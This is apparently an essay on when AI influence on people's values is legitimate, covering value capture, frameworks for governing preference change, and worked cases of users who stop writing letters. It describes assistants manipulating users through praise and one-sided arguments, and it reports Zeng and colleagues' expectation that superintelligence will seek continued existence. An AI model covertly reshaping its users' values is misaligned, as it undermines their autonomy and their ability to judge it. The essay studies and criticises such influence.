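A system can also get closer to people's values if those values become simpler. *The message hidden within the pattern*, published in *AI and Society* in 2026, calls this the "reverse alignment problem". It argues that people can either try to fit machines to the full complexity of human values, which is notoriously difficult, or "reduce and simplify human values" until machines can satisfy them.

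It proposes value capture, a concept from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, as the mechanism. Someone replaces a rich value with a proxy that a system can measure and maximise. People then see the system's results, for example as scores or rankings, and adopt the proxy as their own aim, often without noticing.

Suppose a person gets 3 points of exercise and 6 points of company from a walk with a friend, and 6 points of exercise and no company from a run alone. The walk is worth 9 points to them and the run is worth 6. A fitness app that records only exercise recommends the run. At first the person ignores it. After a year of weekly exercise scores, they stop counting company when they choose, so they now agree with the app's recommendation. By their old values, each run leaves them 3 points worse off than the walk would.

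The nudge towards delegating made the person like something more, whereas here the person has stopped caring about something the app couldn't record, which makes them easier to please. No one had to plan this, and the app doesn't need a reward for changing its user. The paper's description of human values as "surreptitiously modified, modulated, and manipulated" is therefore stronger than its mechanism requires, because people can be captured by a score that its designer offered in good faith.

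The paper claims that this process is already under way. Companies do build systems around simple proxies, and recommender systems commonly treat a click as a sign of what a person wants. The paper also quotes Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, on techniques that turn the messiness of feelings into something quantitative and trackable. But both examples concern what machines record, and neither shows that people have changed. A camera system can reduce a person's feelings to "80 percent happy" in its database without changing how the person feels.

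The claim about values needs evidence that people adopt the proxy. A researcher would have to find people who gave up part of what they cared about because a system didn't count it, and compare them with similar people who never saw the score. No study of AI use discussed so far has done this, and some evidence goes against the claim. The listeners who pressed "like" more often when they believed a music player was learning from it made themselves easier for a machine to read, but they did so to get the music they already wanted. Machine-readable behavior is therefore not enough to show value capture.

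Measures often serve people's values, too. Someone with diabetes who watches their blood sugar closely still cares about their health and uses the number to track a part of it they can't feel. They would be captured only if they kept improving the number after doing so had stopped helping them. People may also simplify a value deliberately, as when a family that argues about money agrees to save a fixed sum each month and stop discussing it.

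Another counterargument is that recent AI may reduce the pressure on people to simplify their goals. The fitness app could not record the friend, but a language model can take in a sentence like "I want to exercise more, but not if it means seeing less of Sam" and plan accordingly. If the reverse alignment problem comes from machines that can only handle crude measures, machines that can handle descriptions should reduce it.

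This is probably the best reason to doubt that the problem must grow as AI improves, but it isn't decisive. As Carroll and colleagues note, existing methods model what people want with a single reward function, so simple scores still shape even systems that can read rich descriptions. Much also depends on what a product shows its users. The same model could ask how the walk with Sam went, or it could give the week a score of 74 out of 100, which would give the user a number to start living by.

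### What the two-way framework permits

Shen and colleagues, who developed the two-way framework, know about the first of these dangers, since their December 2025 tutorial covers Carroll's model. They list the competing objectives in the tutorial but don't choose one. Under the framework's definition, successfully nudging a person towards delegating would still count as progress in both directions, because the assistant ends up doing what the person values and the person has adapted to the assistant.

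The tutorial's safeguard is that people should be able to identify an AI system's strategies and intervene in them. This could stop the nudge if the assistant had to disclose it beforehand, while the person still valued their own work more. Afterwards, the person could see the whole strategy and not want to intervene. The safeguard's success here therefore depends on when people can identify the strategy, which the safeguard doesn't specify.

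Of these dangers, the framework comes closest to forbidding stale personalisation. Under the framework, developers should "co-evolve AI with changes in humans and society", and a developer whose assistant still treats a new parent as a childless employee has not done that. But a developer could follow this instruction fully and still build the assistant that nudges its user.

The framework only partly addresses the simplification of people's values. Shen and colleagues want systems to draw out "nuanced and contextual human values", which would count against an app that covers only exercise. But the framework does not ask that people's own values stay nuanced. A person who has stopped valuing company would report simpler values when asked, and drawing those values out more carefully would only produce a more accurate record of the result of the capture.

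A framework could close these gaps by forbidding AI systems to influence people's values at all. But by Carroll's comparison, that rule often leaves a system with nothing useful to do, and it would forbid the jazz lesson as well as the nudge. Since the two have identical scores, the lesson must be acceptable and the nudge unacceptable because of something the scores leave out, such as whether the person asked for the lesson and knew its purpose.

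## When a change of values is legitimate

The jazz lesson would change what the listener values, yet few people would object to it. People have always picked up values from the people around them and the tools they use. A new nurse may come to care more about patience, and buying a first car may lead someone to care more about being free to leave. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that values and behaviour shape each other.

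Protecting people's present values from all influence would also preserve their moral mistakes. People today presumably have moral blind spots, and AI might help them notice some. A person who asks a chatbot how farmers raise hens may learn facts that make them care about animals for the first time, just as they might from a book.

### Values that people and AI shape together

Some researchers go further and make joint change part of the goal. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) doubt that human supervision alone could ensure the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain. They want humans to oversee the AI and make the final decision, and they want the AI to have a sense of self and empathy so that it cares about people of its own accord.

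They argue that human values also "need to be adaptable to change". They see no reason to expect a superintelligence to keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for rights such as privacy and continued existence. They reason that AI would have good grounds for living in harmony with people if the two designed shared values together. Under their draft principles, people should show empathy, respect an AI's privacy and adapt the law. AI should be altruistic and safe, and both sides should trust each other and respect each other's autonomy.

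Zeng and colleagues call these principles very initial. They limit joint design to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) because they think less capable systems couldn't take part. The proposal therefore doesn't involve people adopting the values of less capable systems, such as shopping assistants.

One case for aligning humans to AI combines two arguments, the first stronger than the second. The first is that if some AI systems turn out to have interests, people ought to take those interests into account. Learning to respect an AI's privacy would then be ordinary moral progress. The second is that people should adapt so that superintelligence will treat them well. That may be prudent, but by the same reasoning, people in an occupied country should adopt whatever values the occupier insists on. Leaving the final decision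 to humans is only a partial safeguard, because AI would have helped shape the values they use to decide.

### Governing how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes rules for how an AI system may influence people's preferences, without specifying which values people should end up with. It starts from the claims that preferences have layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people form them partly through interaction, including the act of stating them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both figures give the same information.

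Their model builds on the one in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, but it tracks the person's beliefs separately from their preferences, divides the preferences into layers, and counts the way a product presents information as an influence on both. The AI estimates the person's well-being over the whole interaction and looks for the plan that raises it most, but it may choose only from plans that meet five conditions:

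- **Inner coherence:** the plan doesn't set the person's layers of preference against each other for long, for example by encouraging them to work such long hours to support their family that family life suffers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, the person doesn't wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences stay within set limits of where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
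- **Epistemic integrity:** the plan doesn't worsen factual errors that affect the person's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

Bounded influence has two parts. One caps the gap between the person's preferences and the baseline at any single step. The other adds up the gaps over time:

total influence = sum over all steps of the distance between expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline

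Suppose a person's deviations from their starting values, added up over every time step, may not exceed 1. If their weight on privacy shifts by 0.4 for two steps and then returns, the total is 0.8, but if it shifts by 0.1 and stays there, the total reaches 1 in ten steps. The rule therefore restricts small lasting changes more than large temporary ones. This makes sense when manipulation has a lasting effect, but someone who comes to love jazz and keeps loving it for life would also eventually exceed any fixed limit.

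Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and leave open how to measure these quantities. They don't claim their five conditions are the only correct ones. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Epistemic integrity covers factual errors but not moral disagreements, so it doesn't distinguish a good moral argument from a bad one that is factually accurate.

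*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) shares the view that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, and adds that people should be able to learn of the influence, contest it and reverse it. It also calls for measures of well-being that don't depend on what people buy or use, since an AI that shapes preferences can increase both purchases and use.

### Sour grapes

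Philosophers were discussing suspect changes in preferences long before modern AI. In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people limit what they want to what they can get. He asks why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options has shaped those wants. Going without the grapes doesn't seem to harm the fox, but only because it stopped wanting them when it couldn't have them.

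The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme case: if preferences adapted without limit, anything would satisfy them. By the same reasoning, a developer whose users adapted completely could claim perfect alignment for any product.

Elster doesn't object to character planning, in which people deliberately adjust their wants to their circumstances. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains how this differs from adaptive preference formation. The difference can't just be that character planning is conscious, because people also become hungry without deciding to, and nothing is wrong with that. Colburn's own test is whether the influence on a preference is covert, meaning that it could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. The fox can't think "I believe these grapes are sour only because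 I can't reach them" and go on believing they are sour for that reason.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument doesn't show anything wrong with preferences formed this way. This reply has some merit, because a preference can have a poor origin and still be good to have. Someone might take up cycling because of an advertisement they barely noticed and enjoy it for thirty years.

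Adapting one's preferences to one's options can also be sensible. A violinist who injures a hand and comes to love conducting needn't be fooling herself about the violin. One defence of such preferences is that they are worth acting on if the person approves of them on reflection, whatever caused them.

### Who gives the approval

Approval on reflection can be an unreliable test, because the change may have shaped the standards by which the person judges it. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has learned from childhood to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but on reflection she disapproves of her own reluctance. Her upbringing gave her the standards she reflects with, so her disapproval is poor evidence that she ought to obey. Colburn therefore requires independence as well as approval, and rules out covert influence on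 the reflection itself.

The reflective endorsement test in *Constructive Alignment* has the same weakness, because it relies on the person's preferences after the change. The person whom the assistant nudged into delegating would pass the test. Using the person's earlier preferences instead would rule out the jazz lesson.

A partial solution is to ask whether the person would have agreed beforehand to the process that changed their values. Someone who doesn't appreciate jazz can still agree to a lesson that might change that. A worker probably would not agree to let an assistant keep interrupting them until they preferred to delegate. But people sometimes change for the better through processes they would have refused, as when a bigot has to share an office with someone they despise and the two become friends.

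### Learning to value something new

Agreeing to such a lesson is puzzling, because the listener seems to have no reason to pursue something they don't value. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of a book on aspiration, Callard (2018) presents this as a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, they have only worked out what they already cared about, but if it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happened to them.

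According to Callard, people can work towards a value they only partly grasp. Someone moved by one concert may keep listening to classical music without being able to say what is good about it. Their efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover they are trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that the reasons for such learning can't be derived from a person's current desires. In a review of *Aspiration*, Thomason describes how people approach parenthood this way, by imagining it, reading about it and spending time with children.

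In Callard's account, aspirants change their values through their own work, whereas the system converted Bob. Without this distinction, Bob's conversion might also seem legitimate if the later self sets the standard. Effort shows that a change is partly the person's own doing, but it doesn't show that the new value is worth having, since many conspiracy theorists also work hard at developing their views.

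Callard's remarks about helpers are more directly useful for judging AI. An aspirant can't leave the understanding of a value to a mentor the way a patient can leave medical knowledge to a doctor. The help should also decrease over time, as it does for a child learning to ride a bicycle. If an AI assistant teaches someone to love poetry, that person should need its help less and less to enjoy a poem.

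### Two people who stop writing letters

Suppose Ruth and Daniel used to write long letters to their friends, and each gave writing their own letters a weight of 0.8. An AI assistant now writes most of their letters, and for both of them that weight has dropped to 0.3.

Ruth realised that she was spending evenings on letters when she could have been visiting people. She asked the assistant for arguments on both sides, talked to two of the friends who received her letters, and decided that seeing people mattered more. She still writes a letter now and then, and could easily go back to writing more.

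Daniel began delegating his letters to an AI assistant during a busy month. Each time, the assistant praised him for using his time well. Two years later, he can't get past the first sentence on his own and says that writing letters was never worth the trouble.

| Test | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Did the want shrink to fit the available options? | No | Yes, if he lost the skill first |
| Would the change survive knowledge of its cause? | Yes | Doubtful |
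| Does the person approve now? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the earlier self have accepted the process? | Probably | Probably not |
| Did the person work towards a value they only partly grasped? | Probably not | No |
| How far are they from the baseline, if they would otherwise have stayed at 0.8? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can the person go back? | Yes | Only by relearning |

Present approval and distance from the baseline don't distinguish the two. Elster's test depends on the order of events. If Daniel stopped caring while he could still write, he didn't adapt his wants to his options, and the praise would better explain the change. He could still fail Colburn's test. But if he learned how the praise had worked on him and found good reasons of his own to delegate, the praise would no longer be the right explanation, and he would pass from then on. If Bruckner is right, a hidden cause is not in itself an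 objection.

Ruth's change doesn't clearly count as aspiration, because she seems to have applied a value she already held, being close to her friends. That isn't a flaw in the change, since Callard describes one good way of acquiring values, and people can also change by thinking through the values they have.

The other conditions in *Constructive Alignment* give Daniel little protection. His preferences are now coherent, and epistemic integrity helps only if the praise misled him about the facts, such as whether his friends noticed. Empowerment might have preserved his ability to write, but it applies most strongly when the AI is unsure what he wants. Two years of steady delegation would make the AI more confident that he wants to delegate, so the protection would weaken as his skill declined.

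Daniel's case also combines a lost skill with praise, though either can occur without the other. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill needn't disempower anyone. People who can't navigate by the stars are no worse off if they have GPS. The loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly see the danger in "unstructured delegation", where people hand over evaluation without setting limits. They point out that people have always relied on tools for some of their thinking.

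On this view, Daniel loses little if the assistant writes the letter announcing his change of address, but writing a condolence letter himself may be part of what he owes a friend. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which Claude users sent partners, relatives or others close to them messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many soon expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

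If Ruth eventually lost her skill at writing too, her decision would still have been reasonable when she made it. People make irreversible changes for good reasons, such as having children. Being able to reverse a change protects people against mistakes, but a change can be legitimate without it. The praise is the more serious problem in Daniel's case, because it gave him a motive that had nothing to do with whether letters are worth writing.

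### Reasons and mismatches

Ruth changed her values for reasons she learned partly through an AI. Suppose a third person, Mei, also lowers the weight she puts on personal letters from 0.8 to 0.3, but only because the assistant puts little weight on them and she is tired of disagreeing with it.

One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that the developer updates the assistant overnight so that it treats personal letters as precious. Ruth's evenings are as short as before, so she has no reason to change back. Mei's only reason for changing has disappeared. Daniel might recover his interest in letters if the assistant began to praise him for writing them, which suggests that he wasn't responding to reasons when he lost it.

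An assistant could steer people by giving them arguments for only one side, even if every argument was true and relevant. Ruth had some protection against this because she asked for both sides and consulted friends who had no stake in whether she used the assistant.

People also can't always tell what moved them, so developers shouldn't rely on their explanations alone. Researchers could test the assistant's influence by giving 1,000 people the same balanced arguments about letters, telling half that the assistant values personal letters highly and half that it doesn't. If both groups' views changed by about the same amount, the assistant's supposed opinion would have made little difference. If each group moved towards the opinion it was told the assistant held, people would just be matching the assistant, unless they had good grounds for trusting its judgement.

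### When the AI is the better moral reasoner

The hard case is a disagreement in which the AI is more likely to be right. Suppose that whenever Ruth and the assistant disagree about what is right, the assistant is right 80 percent of the time and Ruth 20 percent. Each disagreement is then evidence that Ruth is wrong, and if she can't tell when the assistant is wrong, she would do best to accept its answer every time. It then seems reasonable for her to change her mind because the AI disagrees with her.

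An AI's moral judgement is certainly a reason to think again, and sometimes a reason to act. Suppose an assistant tells Ruth that it would be wrong to send a grieving friend a letter without admitting that she didn't write it. She can't quite follow the argument, but she should admit it anyway, because doing so would be little trouble. Sharma and colleagues warn that even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs. Disempowerment is a real harm, but avoiding it would be a poor excuse for wronging the friend.

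Even here, a better explanation of why the silence is wrong is that the friend would take the letter as a sign of Ruth's own thought and care. The assistant's opinion may be the best evidence of that wrong, but it doesn't make the silence wrong. If an update reversed the opinion, Ruth would have to ask which version had been right, and she couldn't settle that by agreeing with the assistant.

People can also accept a verdict about what they ought to value and still not value it, as Callard notes. Ruth could admit that the assistant wrote the letter and feel that the matter was trivial. To care about it, she would have to come to see what was wrong, and a better moral reasoner could help by offering examples and answering her objections. If some moral truths are beyond human understanding, people could follow the AI's advice about them as patients follow a doctor's, but they would be acting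 on values they didn't hold.

The 80 percent figure would be very hard to establish because moral questions have no clear test of success, such as winning a chess game. Researchers could compare the AI's answers with judgements that people reached after long reflection, but they would have to record those judgements before the people heard from any AI. Otherwise, agreement might only show that the AI had influenced them. Even then, the comparison couldn't confirm the AI's answers to questions on which it is supposed to surpass the wisest people. For those questions, people would have to check its arguments for false premises and ask critics and rival systems to find other flaws. An AI whose arguments failed this scrutiny might still be right, but people would have little reason to change their values to match its answers.
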